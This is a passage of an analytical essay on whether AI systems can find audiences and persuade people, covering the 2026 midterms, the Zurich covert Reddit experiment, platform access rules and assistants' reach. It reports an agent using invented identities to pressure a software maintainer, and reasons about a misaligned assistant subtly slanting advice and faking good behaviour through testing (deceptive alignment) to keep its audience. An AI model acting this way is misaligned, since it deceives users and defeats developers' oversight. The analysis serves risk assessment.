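*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a political science paper not yet peer reviewed at the time, had made a similar forecast in May 2026. It predicts that AI will reinforce existing patterns of exposure more than change them. According to the paper, AI will matter more by letting groups with few resources produce and monitor far more content, and by letting states that control AI development build their preferred narratives into the technology. Neither effect depends on AI being especially persuasive, and in the second case the state is using an audience that the AI product already has.

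Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency in the world can now use models that beat expert persuaders, so if this ability carried over to real life, somebody should have noticed. He found no sign of it in elections, in foreign influence operations or on social media. He argues that persuasion is easier in experiments because participants volunteer their attention, read long messages and trust the AI by default. Their willingness to take part also suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. He limits the claim to direct persuasion by argument, excluding cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations.

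Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used ChatGPT, published in 2024, when models were much weaker. None of the five operations in it scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. More recent operations seem to have had the same trouble finding an audience. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, the analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts, active on X before the 2026 elections, got most of their attention from within their own circles.

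### The 2026 midterm elections

Tadepalli's main case is the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 advertisements made with AI and more than $187 million spent promoting them. CNA puts the spending for 2024 at about $50,000. Republicans sponsored most of the advertisements, and Democrats won by a landslide. Two of the Democrats shown in the fakes, Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and James Talarico in Texas, won their Senate races.

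These advertisements are weak evidence of how well AI persuades, because people chose the messages and bought the airtime, while AI supplied the pictures. Many also showed scenes too absurd to believe, which may have made voters see them as manipulative. The advertisements do show that reaching viewers was still expensive when production was cheap, since the $187 million went on showing them to viewers.

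Tadepalli also argues from the polls. If AI advertising had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion, because some of the campaigns known to have used AI to hold text conversations with voters were Democratic. El-Sayed's paid $170,000 to Daisychain, which provides such conversations, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning*. The four-point miss could therefore be read as evidence that AI texting persuades voters, but an election result has too many causes for either inference to be safe.

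Text conversations are better evidence, because in them an AI does the talking and has to find a listener first. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how a campaign gives an AI agent its website, speeches and press releases, and the agent texts voters, records what they care about and sometimes tries to change their minds. The agent can hold thousands of conversations a day. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent more than 3 million messages and got more than 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 messages. A partner at the firm was pleased and said that people engage. Tadepalli cites another campaign, in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Of those, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

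These rates are close to those in Chen's recruitment trials, where 0.4% of the accounts reached by the first Meta campaign produced a conversation, as did 1.2% of those who saw the gift-card advertisement. The methods and audiences differed, and the figures measure slightly different things, but in every case about 98% or more of the people contacted did not talk to the AI.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured persuasion in a randomized experiment rather than inferring it from election results. The experiment assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One version argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing that it was doing so. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight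 weeks of undisclosed argument shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

So the chatbot mostly didn't influence even the people who were already using it on this subject, probably for two reasons. An economic policy may seldom come up when someone is asking for help with an e-mail, and an argument slipped into another conversation may be weaker than one that a person sits down to hear. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

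### Late adoption and poor measurement

One reply to Tadepalli is that he looked too early. Katie Harbath, who runs the consulting firm Anchor Change, told CBS News that campaigns were "still very much in the experimental stage" with AI texting. Voters are also still taking up the technology. According to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), published at Princeton, between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey. That range is too wide to be a good basis for judging how much influence chatbots had.

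The late-adoption reply gains support if response rates hold steady or rise as AI texting spreads, but if they fall, voters' attention was the limit all along. Adoption by more campaigns doesn't make a voter more willing to answer, and voters who get ten such messages a week may answer fewer of them. People who grow used to confiding in AI might become more willing to talk to one that contacts them first, though nothing in the midterm figures shows this yet.

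The other, stronger reply concerns measurement. If a campaign texts every voter in a state, gets replies from 1.7% of them and shifts those people by 5 points, its effect on the whole electorate is 0.085 percentage points. If each conversation worked as well as the open one in Kalla's experiment, the effect would still be only about 0.36 points. Polls that missed by four points could not have detected either effect. Because so few people replied, we would expect to see no effect whether or not the AI persuaded the people it talked to.

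A randomised trial could do better, but a simple one that texts one group of voters and leaves another alone would need more than five million people in each group to detect 0.085 points reliably. A more efficient trial would have an AI invite both groups to talk, then argue for the candidate with one group and chat about something neutral with the other, and would compare only those who reply. About 1,600 conversations in each group would then be enough to detect a 5-point effect, provided that nearly everyone answered a follow-up survey. At a reply rate of 1.7%, that means texting fewer than 100,000 voters per group, which a firm that has already sent 3 million messages could easily do.

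Some effects would not show up in election results. In the last days before the midterms, the Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask their own accounts the same election questions with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly towards each user's own party, by about 0.10 standard deviations. If this changes anyone's mind, it pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so the vote totals could stay the same. The experts CNA interviewed add that some operations may remain undiscovered, that private messaging apps are hard to track, and that researchers depend on social media companies for data.

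These replies leave room for effects that nobody has measured, but they don't show where an audience would come from. Some people who want one have started trying to reach voters through the chatbots that voters already consult, so that they don't have to draw voters to their own websites. Hindustan Times reports that candidates now design their websites for AI agents to read, and that the cybersecurity firm VisionHeight found dozens of apparently AI-generated sites posing as local newspapers, built to trick chatbots into giving favourable coverage.

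## Getting onto platforms that other people run

People spend much of their time online on social networks, messaging apps and e-mail services that no AI developer owns. An AI that needed an audience and could not pay for advertisements might look for one there. *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, claims that chatbots connected to other software "can seamlessly analyse audiences, generate targeted content, and distribute it efficiently". A model can do the analysis and writing on its developer's servers, but distribution takes place on the platforms' servers, under rules that the platforms' owners can change.

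### Permission to post and the chance of being read

A message from an outsider has to get through several gates before a person reads it. Not every platform has all of them.

| Gate | Who operates it | What it costs an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Account creation | The platform | An e-mail address or phone number, and a new one for every account that gets banned |
| Identity checks | The platform or a firm it hires | Documents, a face scan or a registered business, which an AI would have to borrow or fake |
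| Limits on volume | The platform | More accounts, or a fee for automated access |
| Ranking by the feed | The platform's software, guided by readers' votes and clicks | Advertising, or posts that people choose to pass on |
| Moderation | Company staff, volunteers and automatic filters | Lost accounts, along with any followers they had |
| Legal blocks | Courts, regulators and the platform's lawyers | Penalties for the person or company behind the AI |

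An account that passes the first three gates has permission to post. Ranking then largely determines whether anyone sees the posts.

On Moltbook, a social network built for AI agents, posting was clearly easier than finding an audience. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), one account wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours, typically about two seconds apart, so limits on volume can't have been strict. Four other accounts, which the study traces to a single human operator, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of the site's total, but 97–99% of the posts they commented on had fewer than ten upvotes. Upvotes are only a rough guide to readership, and a site full of agents may not resemble one full of people.

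Nobody owns e-mail as a whole, so almost anyone can send a message. The harder step is reaching the inbox, since the recipient's mail provider decides whether the message goes there or to the spam folder. Getting an app into an app store takes more work than sending an e-mail because the store inspects the app before listing it. Once the app is listed, people still have to search for it among a great many others.

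Paid advertisements bypass the ranking gate, at the prices discussed earlier, and fraudsters use them on a large scale. Business Standard's *Meta faces EU warning over scam ads on Facebook, Instagram* reports a preliminary finding by the European Commission that Meta had failed to take measures to detect the fake accounts behind scam advertisements. The Commission counted millions of deceptive advertisements with billions of views in the EU. Meta rejects the finding and says it took down 159 million advertisements in a year and removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams. Both sets of figures can be right, because the operators of a profitable enough fraud can treat banned accounts as a running cost and buy more. An AI trying to change opinions would not have that income to replace its accounts.

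For years, Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums, let programmers connect their bots for free through its application programming interface, or API, which lets one program use another. It began charging for this access on 1 July 2023. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,389 bots and found that their new posts fell to almost nothing immediately after the change, then partly recovered. The fee can't explain the whole decline, because the number of active bots had been falling since early 2022.

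These were mostly helpful bots that users had recognised and rated. Sun and colleagues expect that their sample misses many covert bots, whose operators may delete them quickly. This is a serious limitation here because the fee applies to bots that use the official connection, and a program posing as an ordinary user might avoid it. Such a program would still have to get past the moderators, including volunteers in each forum who set up Reddit's own moderation bot to enforce their rules. That bot has posted more than 600 million comments since 2015 and is now about ten times as active as all the other bots in the study combined.

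### The University of Zurich experiment

The best-known test of covert AI persuasion on a public platform took place in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta".

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies from accounts that appeared to belong to people. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's anonymous summary of its results, describes three versions of the system. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model made from the poster's earlier writing. The third used a model trained on past replies that had earned deltas. In each case the system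 drafted 16 replies and another model chose the best. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content before it was posted.

The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those in the community's own style 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. Tailoring replies to the poster made no clear difference, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that tailoring adds little.

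The claimed rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the team replied to, because the team discarded every post that was later deleted. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. Assuming equal group sizes, the published rates imply about 70 deltas. If the 583 discarded posts had produced none, the AI's success rate would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

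The Decoder gives larger totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. The team wrote its summary while the experiment was still running, which may explain some of the difference. So the advantage over the average human reply is probably real, but a sixfold advantage is doubtful.

Alpert and Adams (2025) also object, in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, that the study did not control for other bots and trolls. Some of the accounts the AI persuaded may have been AI themselves. A delta is also a small concession that is easy to give, and the team did not ask months later whether the poster still held the new view.

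The experiment's setting made it easy for the AI to get an audience. The posters had asked strangers to contradict them and were waiting for replies, and the forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the original view. So the AI had the willing listeners that the campaigns described earlier struggled to find, but it addressed only one poster at a time. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) studied an archive of the comments that Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. It contained 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, so the AI had replied to perhaps 1,500 people, or 0.04% of the forum's users. An unknown number of bystanders also read the comments.

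The accounts also relied on the lack of identity checks. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the accounts claimed an identity in 43% of their comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. They posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Reddit lets people write under pseudonyms, so nobody could ask for proof. We can't tell from the study how many deltas depended on these inventions.

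### How the experiment came to light

The researchers revealed the accounts themselves, which no user or moderator had done, when they wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had finished. The moderators complained to the university and, on 26 April, told the forum's users. In their announcement, *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) said that they would have refused permission and that the forum banned undisclosed AI content. They also said that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without first consulting the ethics commission, which had approved a different approach.

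The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. The researchers later apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The persuasion rates therefore come from a draft that never went through peer review.

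When the moderators made their announcement, Reddit had already removed all but 13 of the accounts. Alpert and Adams put the number removed at 21 out of 34, or 62%, though they note some confusion over the order of events. Reddit's chief legal officer said that the company had detected many of the fake accounts but had not known about the project. Both statements can be true, because a platform can ban an account for breaking its rules without knowing who runs it or that an AI writes its posts.

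The team's summary reports that users never voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments, and concludes that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. That conclusion holds for readers, who saw one plausible comment at a time. But Reddit could also see how the accounts behaved and perhaps how they were connected, and it found most of them. Examining accounts may therefore still work when examining text no longer does, although nobody outside Reddit knows how it identified these accounts.

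The removals did little to reduce the reach the AI had already achieved. Its 34 accounts had posted 1,532 comments, an average of about 45 each, and removing an account doesn't make a poster forget an argument they have already read. The AI lost future access to the channel, which would have mattered more if it had needed to befriend people over months, as in Barnes's scenarios.

The experiment is weaker evidence of what an AI could do alone, because people ran the accounts and approved every comment. It tested whether AI-written arguments would pass in a channel that humans set up and ran.

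### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Platforms could close part of this gap by asking each user for proof of personhood, which is evidence that a human is behind an account and has not already used that evidence for another. In most proposals, a trusted issuer checks a person once and gives them a digital credential. The issuer might be a government that inspects documents or a company that scans faces or eyes. The person then shows the credential to a platform, which learns that they are a unique human and, if the system works as intended, nothing else. Reddit had a plan for face checks by March 2026, which Sun and colleagues cite.

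Limiting each person to one credential would mainly make accounts harder to get in bulk. The Zurich team would have needed 34 willing people for its 34 accounts, and a network of 100,000 fake accounts would need 100,000. Bans would also be more effective, because the owner of a banned account could not simply register again.

But a credential doesn't prove who writes the posts. Its holder can paste in text from a chatbot, or rent the account to someone who does. People already take surveys for a few dollars, so some would presumably rent out a credential if the risk seemed low. An AI that had money or a few loyal followers could get accounts this way, although each one would depend on a person who could tell others, change their mind or ask for more.

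Credentials also have drawbacks for honest users. Reddit's culture depends on anonymity, and people discuss illness or abuse there because nothing ties their accounts to their names. A well-designed credential would keep that separation, but users would have to trust the issuer. People who lack documents or are unwilling to have their faces scanned could lose access. Credentials also address only AI that pretends to be human, not AI that people knowingly consult, as when they call an assistant into a public argument on a social network, a practice that Hackenburg and colleagues mention.

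### Chatbots on WhatsApp

Openly labelled assistants have also had trouble with platforms. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, lets businesses connect their systems to its messaging service through an API. Before 15 October 2025, the terms of this service placed no limit on general-purpose AI assistants (European Commission, 2026), so OpenAI and others could offer their chatbots inside an app that people already had on their phones. This was an inbound channel, where users chose which assistant to chat with.

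In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to exclude rival AI assistants, leaving Meta AI as the only one on the service. Rivals had access until January 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* (2026). No one had accused the excluded chatbots of misleading anybody; they lost access because Meta controls what can run on WhatsApp. They kept their own apps and websites, so they probably lost only part of their audience.

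Italy's competition authority acted first against the ban, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation in December. In March 2026, Meta let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. In April, the Commission found that the fee appeared to have the same effect as the ban, and it extended its case to Italy (PPC Land, *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*, 2026). On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five days.

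The order lasts until June 2029 or until the investigation ends, whichever comes first, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue for disobeying it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta said that it would appeal and that the Commission was giving some of the world's largest companies a paid product for free. ChatGPT has since returned to WhatsApp, according to t3n's *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp* (2026), while the main investigation continues.

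A regulator can make a platform reverse a decision to shut out a rival's assistant, but how far that power extends depends on the legal reasoning. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that the Commission considers Meta dominant among consumer messaging apps in Europe, and that it treats withdrawing access more strictly than refusing to grant it in the first place. A platform that had never admitted outside assistants would therefore be harder to force open, which gives cautious platforms a reason not to admit any.

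The order could make a misaligned assistant slightly harder to remove, because a platform that expects a regulator to challenge it may hesitate to cut off a competitor's product, even with a good reason. But Meta had excluded a whole class of products, and MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists arguments for doing so about technical strain, fees and whether rivals needed WhatsApp at all, with none about safety. A platform that blocked one assistant because it was deceiving users would presumably have a much stronger case.

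Neither the ban nor the order affects Meta AI. A platform's owner needs no outside permission to offer its own assistant there. If that assistant were misaligned, the company best placed to cut it off would be the same company that put it in the app.

### An agent that makes its own approach

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that AI agents with live internet access had taken unauthorised actions. These included using invented identities to press the maintainer of a software project to accept code, which the maintainer refused.

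This comes closer than the Zurich experiment to an AI finding its own audience, because the agents contacted someone without a human asking them to. That person evidently dealt with the request. In Zaller's terms, they received the message but did not accept it. Because agents can make contact unprompted, an argument that assumes an AI will wait for people to come to it would be wrong.

The approach also went to someone whose role makes them easy to contact. Many software projects are open to suggestions from strangers, and maintainers have to read them and turn some down, since bad code can harm everyone who uses the software. A maintainer who accepts a stranger's code takes responsibility for it, and so risks more than a poster on r/ChangeMyView, who risks almost nothing by giving a delta to a persuasive stranger.

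One maintainer's refusal is weak evidence that such pressure will generally fail. Invented supporters might sway a more tired or less careful maintainer, and the same agent can write to a thousand projects. The refusal does illustrate that an unfamiliar agent lacks the trust earned through past advice. The same maintainer might well accept a suggestion from a coding assistant that had given good advice every day for a year.

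## The audience that comes with a widely used assistant

A coding assistant that has given a user good advice for a year already has that user's attention. So does ChatGPT when someone opens it for the fifth time that day, because the user chose the product and typed the first message. One argument is that a misaligned model inside such a product would therefore have an audience without having to build one.

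1. AI assistants already talk with hundreds of millions of people.
2. These people bring their own attention, and usually some trust.
3. The model shapes what the assistant tells them.

**Conclusion:** a misaligned model in a widely used assistant pays nothing for its reach.

RUSI came close to this argument in 2025, when it described the users of tools like ChatGPT as a "captive audience" and said the risks of AI lie in its widespread adoption. "Captive" is too strong, since users can close the app or switch to a competitor, but the argument doesn't require them to be captive.

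### How many people, and what they ask about

OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Three years earlier it had 100 million weekly users. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the totals OpenAI has announced since, including 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI had already reported 1.2 billion in early autumn, so growth may have slowed, or the company may not have updated the number.

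Google's chief executive said in October that the Gemini app had reached one billion users (Associated Press, *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, 2026). This is a monthly count (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). It includes people who open the app only once a month, so it isn't comparable with ChatGPT's weekly figure, and adding the two would count many people twice. All these numbers come from companies that want to look popular, but even if they are heavily inflated, hundreds of millions of people talk with the assistants.

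It is much harder to say how many of those people ask about politics or about decisions in their own lives. The surveys mentioned earlier of how many Americans ask AI about elections disagree too widely to help much. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* that people at first used ChatGPT mostly for writing and coding and have since moved into health and finance, but he did not give any subject's share of use. He also said ChatGPT now handles about one search-like query for every five on Google, but OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison.

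Any estimate of what this audience is worth therefore has to assume what share of users raise a contestable question, meaning one on which informed people disagree. If, for illustration, 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each raise one such question in a week, that makes 12 million conversations. At the $3.63 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid for advertising in 2025, an outsider would have to spend about $44 million a week to get as many. The weekly bill would be about $4.4 million if the share were 0.1%, and about $218 million if it were 5%.

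The $44 million valuation is far too high for an AI with one narrow goal. An AI that wanted to block a particular law would gain only from conversations about that law, and the 12 million weekly conversations on contestable questions cover subjects as different as rent control, vaccines and whether to leave a marriage. If one in a thousand concerned the law, the AI would have 12,000 useful conversations a week. An outsider could buy that many, with people who had agreed to discuss the law, for about $44,000. The assistant's audience is worth much more to an AI that benefits from something relevant to every conversation, such as people's willingness to follow its advice.

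### Attention and trust

Some voters now consult an assistant before they fill in their ballots. The New Republic (2026) retells a *New York Times* report about a Californian Democrat whose ballot listed 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded it to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, asked which candidates fitted his values, narrowed them to two and finished the whole ballot in half an hour. A woman in Los Angeles County photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. A man in Baltimore said he had spent about 20 hours researching his previous ballot and needed only one hour with Claude.

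Three anecdotes can't show how common this is, but they describe an unusually good situation for a persuader. In Zaller's account, the people who receive the most political messages also know enough to reject the ones that conflict with their outlook. But these voters had asked for the message, and they probably had few settled opinions about the dozens of unfamiliar names in front of them. An assistant could influence them without having to change anyone's mind, by putting one candidate at the top of the list or describing one record a little more warmly than another.

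People may also argue less with a machine. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner who took the opposite side. The partner was always a language model, but the researchers told some participants it was another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and moved further towards its position. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as hard to persuade. Many thought it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed, so they saw little point in disagreeing.

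This reluctance to argue isn't quite trust, and it may not extend to subjects that people care about. Chen and colleagues found that calling their chatbot an AI rather than a teacher made no detectable difference. But they were asking about immigration, and people with a firm view on it may argue with anybody. If that explains the discrepancy, the reluctance matters mostly for small decisions about what to buy, eat or watch.

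In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed treating undisclosed ideological steering by chatbots as possible consumer fraud. In the proposal, the agency says that consumers accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. The New Republic, which is hostile to the proposal, traced the number to a press article about Anthropic's research on its own users. The number is poor evidence of trust, because someone who doesn't check an answer may still doubt or ignore it, and many answers, such as a reworded e-mail, need no checking.

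### Who picks the subject

Users mostly decide when to talk to a chatbot and what to talk about. A model that kept changing the subject to its own topic would annoy people and draw attention to itself. Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, did this in May 2025, when it inserted claims about "white genocide" into answers to questions about baseball.

Memory gives the assistant a little more control. An assistant with stored notes on a user can connect today's question to something the user said months ago, and can tailor its advice to the user's recorded worries and politics. This tailoring is probably the less important effect, since it has added little in experiments. Memory may matter more because it gives users a reason to stay, as a competitor's assistant would have to start from nothing. In the Princeton test, memory tilted answers slightly towards each user's own party,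 so its political effect so far seems to differ between users rather than push everyone the same way.

A user who schedules messages sets the subject once, and the assistant makes contact from then on. If someone asks for a news summary every morning, the model selects the stories, which gives it the same role as the recommendation algorithms that Kokotajlo called feeders.

OpenAI has gone further with "dots", always-on personal agents that act without a prompt. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported their launch on 29 September. A dot watches the e-mail and calendar accounts its owner has connected and flags changes they may have missed, according to Mediasat. *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (RTTNews, 2026) reports that it also draws on the owner's earlier conversations and can monitor websites for updates. Part of ChatGPT has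 thus become an outbound channel, in which the agent chooses what to bring to its owner's attention and when.

That part is still small. OpenAI offers dots only on paid plans and has not said whether other users will get them. It has a little over 100 million paying customers, so dots can reach at most about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users, even if every paying customer turns them on. Owners can see what a dot is doing and stop it, and they have to confirm every payment it makes. But paying customers include many businesses, and OpenAI switches dots on by default for its Enterprise customers.

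OpenAI also plans to give each dot its own e-mail address and later to let dots take notes and answer questions during meetings. The agents would then reach colleagues and clients who may never have opened ChatGPT. A message from a colleague's assistant would have more credibility than one from an unknown agent, because the recipient knows whom to ask about it. The chance that the recipient might ask also limits what the agent could say.

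### Slanted advice in place of argument

As long as users pick the subject, a misaligned assistant would have more opportunities to slant the help they ask for than to argue with them. The strongest experiments on slanted help are by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and their colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them in detail. Altogether, 2,582 people wrote short essays in a word processor. Some of them were shown AI suggestions for continuing the text, each about 24 words long, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. The researchers had instructed the model to favour one side.

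In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, another read a list of the model's arguments before writing, and a control group wrote without help. Afterwards, the people who had received suggestions were nearly half a point more in favour of testing than the control group, on a five-point scale. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

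In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, genetically modified organisms, fracking or voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. The suggestions, this time from GPT-4, leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and right on fracking and voting rights, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. Opinions again moved in the direction of the suggestions, while those of the control group did not change.

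About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports, and most denied that the tool had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants before they wrote and informed others afterwards, but "nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American. The result suggests that a general warning gives people little protection, although changing an opinion on fracking is much easier than winning the trust of someone who has been warned, which Barnes thought unlikely.

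Half a point is an eighth of the range of a five-point scale, which would be about 12 points on a 100-point scale. That is close to the effect of open argument in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The scales are too different for an exact comparison, but the suggestions clearly had a substantial effect, whereas Kalla's chatbot argued covertly for eight weeks and had almost none. The most likely reason is that Williams-Ceci's team assigned the subject, so every participant had to think about it, while Kalla's participants had to bring it up themselves. In the formula for lasting effect, the essay experiments measured the effect per exposure with the share exposed set at 100%.

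They also measured it immediately after the writing task, and nobody knows how much of it lasts. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), a forerunner of these experiments, described its effect on participants as "likely transient" and no greater than that of ordinary advertising. The remark comes from the paper's discussion of ethics, where the researchers were explaining why they had done participants no harm.

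Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions. Seeing a suggestion may therefore be enough to shift opinions, but this result is less secure than the main one because people who ignore suggestions may also differ from other people in their opinions. It is also unclear how well the findings apply to chatbots. UNN's report uses that word for the tools, but participants never held a conversation with one. Williams-Ceci says people may infer their opinions from what they have just written. If so, this mechanism would operate when an assistant helps draft a letter but not when someone only reads an answer.

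*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audits how often models use persuasive techniques in conversation when nobody has asked them to. The researchers took 40 questions from Reddit forums about politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations. They combined each question with 15 styles of user reply, five models and two sets of instructions, one neutral and one telling the model to be persuasive. This produced 6,000 conversations, in which a model also wrote the user's part. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, then checked the replies for 40 techniques.

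| | Models without instructions to persuade | Human comments on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Replies checked | 7,657 | 372 |
| At least one persuasive technique | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Appeal to logic | 68.9% | 22.6% |

All but three of the models' replies used a persuasive technique. Much of this result comes from the definition, which counts giving a reason as an appeal to logic, and most people prefer advice that comes with reasons. Chatbots also tend to write long replies, which leave room for more techniques. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that a message can contain a technique without being persuasive, and because their users were simulated, they could not test whether anyone's opinion changed.

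The audit is more useful for judging what slanted advice would look like. Framing, or presenting facts from a particular angle, appeared in 34.3% of the models' ordinary replies. When the researchers told the models to persuade, framing became much more common, and the share of replies that encouraged users to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points to 3.7%. A model that started to campaign openly would therefore probably write differently, but one that kept its usual style and changed only which reasons it gave would be much harder to tell from an honest one.

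### Separate conversations and a common slant

An assistant with a billion weekly users talks to each of them separately. The developer runs many copies of the model at once, and each copy works from the text of its own conversation, its instructions and whatever the user's account has stored. A copy that has just persuaded one user therefore cannot pass on to the other copies which argument worked. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that each account keeps its own chats and memory, even when one person switches between two accounts on the same phone.

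A slant across all the conversations must therefore come from something the copies share, either their training or their instructions. Grok shows how quickly shared instructions can change an assistant. xAI at one point added a line telling it not to name Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation. In July 2025 the company rewrote the instructions to encourage politically incorrect answers, and Grok spent much of a day praising Hitler. People made both changes. A misaligned model would not normally be able to edit its developer's system prompt, so its slant would more likely come from training.

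Training can also produce an unintended slant. The New Republic describes a study in which researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate chatbots' answers to political questions. The raters, including Democrats, thought that nearly every major model leaned left. The magazine attributes this mainly to the text that models learn from, and adds that some of the supposed bias is just a refusal to confirm conspiracy theories. Whatever the cause, copies of a model can lean the same way in millions of conversations without ever communicating with each other.

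*Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* argues that a small bias can meaningfully influence how people see social groups once a model repeats it in billions of daily interactions. That is plausible, but the study examined associations in language and did not test whether readers' views changed.

Without live coordination, a slant shared by every copy of an assistant works more like a standing policy than a campaign. Every copy can play down the same risk or recommend the same kind of investment, but none can count how many people have taken the advice, shift its efforts to a state where the polls have tightened, or introduce sympathetic users to each other, such as an engineer and a banker. Naaman told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to flip an election. That can be enough, because 20,000 voters switching sides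 changes the margin by 40,000 votes. But an assistant with a fixed slant would influence whoever happened to ask, and many of them would ask after the election or live in another country.

Training could in principle produce a slant that appears only when the user mentions living in a certain state. Agents that browse the web and have e-mail addresses could also get around the separation by leaving messages for one another. Either would bring a misaligned AI closer to running a campaign, but would also leave more evidence than a slight preference in ordinary advice.

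### The price in good behaviour

The free-reach argument is only about money, but a model also has to meet conditions to get its audience. It has to be useful enough for a developer to release it, and it has to pass the developer's tests. After release, it has to keep behaving acceptably, because users can leave and the developer can replace it. To get and keep its audience, a misaligned model therefore has to do what other people want.

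How much the model gives up by behaving well depends on its goals. If they have nothing to do with recipes and spreadsheets, it gives up nothing by helping with them honestly. If its goal is to change what people think about AI regulation, it misses a chance to persuade whenever it answers honestly on that subject, and it is more likely to be noticed each time it slants an answer. Good behaviour therefore limits what the model can do in each conversation but doesn't reduce the number of conversations. If it kept to a tenth of the 12.9 points that AI achieved in open argument, it would still move the 12 million people in the earlier illustration by 1.3 points on average, though on thousands of different questions, and most of the movement would probably fade.

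Defenders of the argument can reply that the model could behave well only until it had its audience, a possibility that AI safety researchers call deceptive alignment. The wait might be short, because the audience comes with the product. OpenAI has changed the model inside ChatGPT many times since 2022 while the number of users kept growing, so a new model gets a share of more than a billion users on the day of its release, along with the trust that earlier models earned. It would have to behave well through training and testing, and perhaps for a few weeks afterwards.

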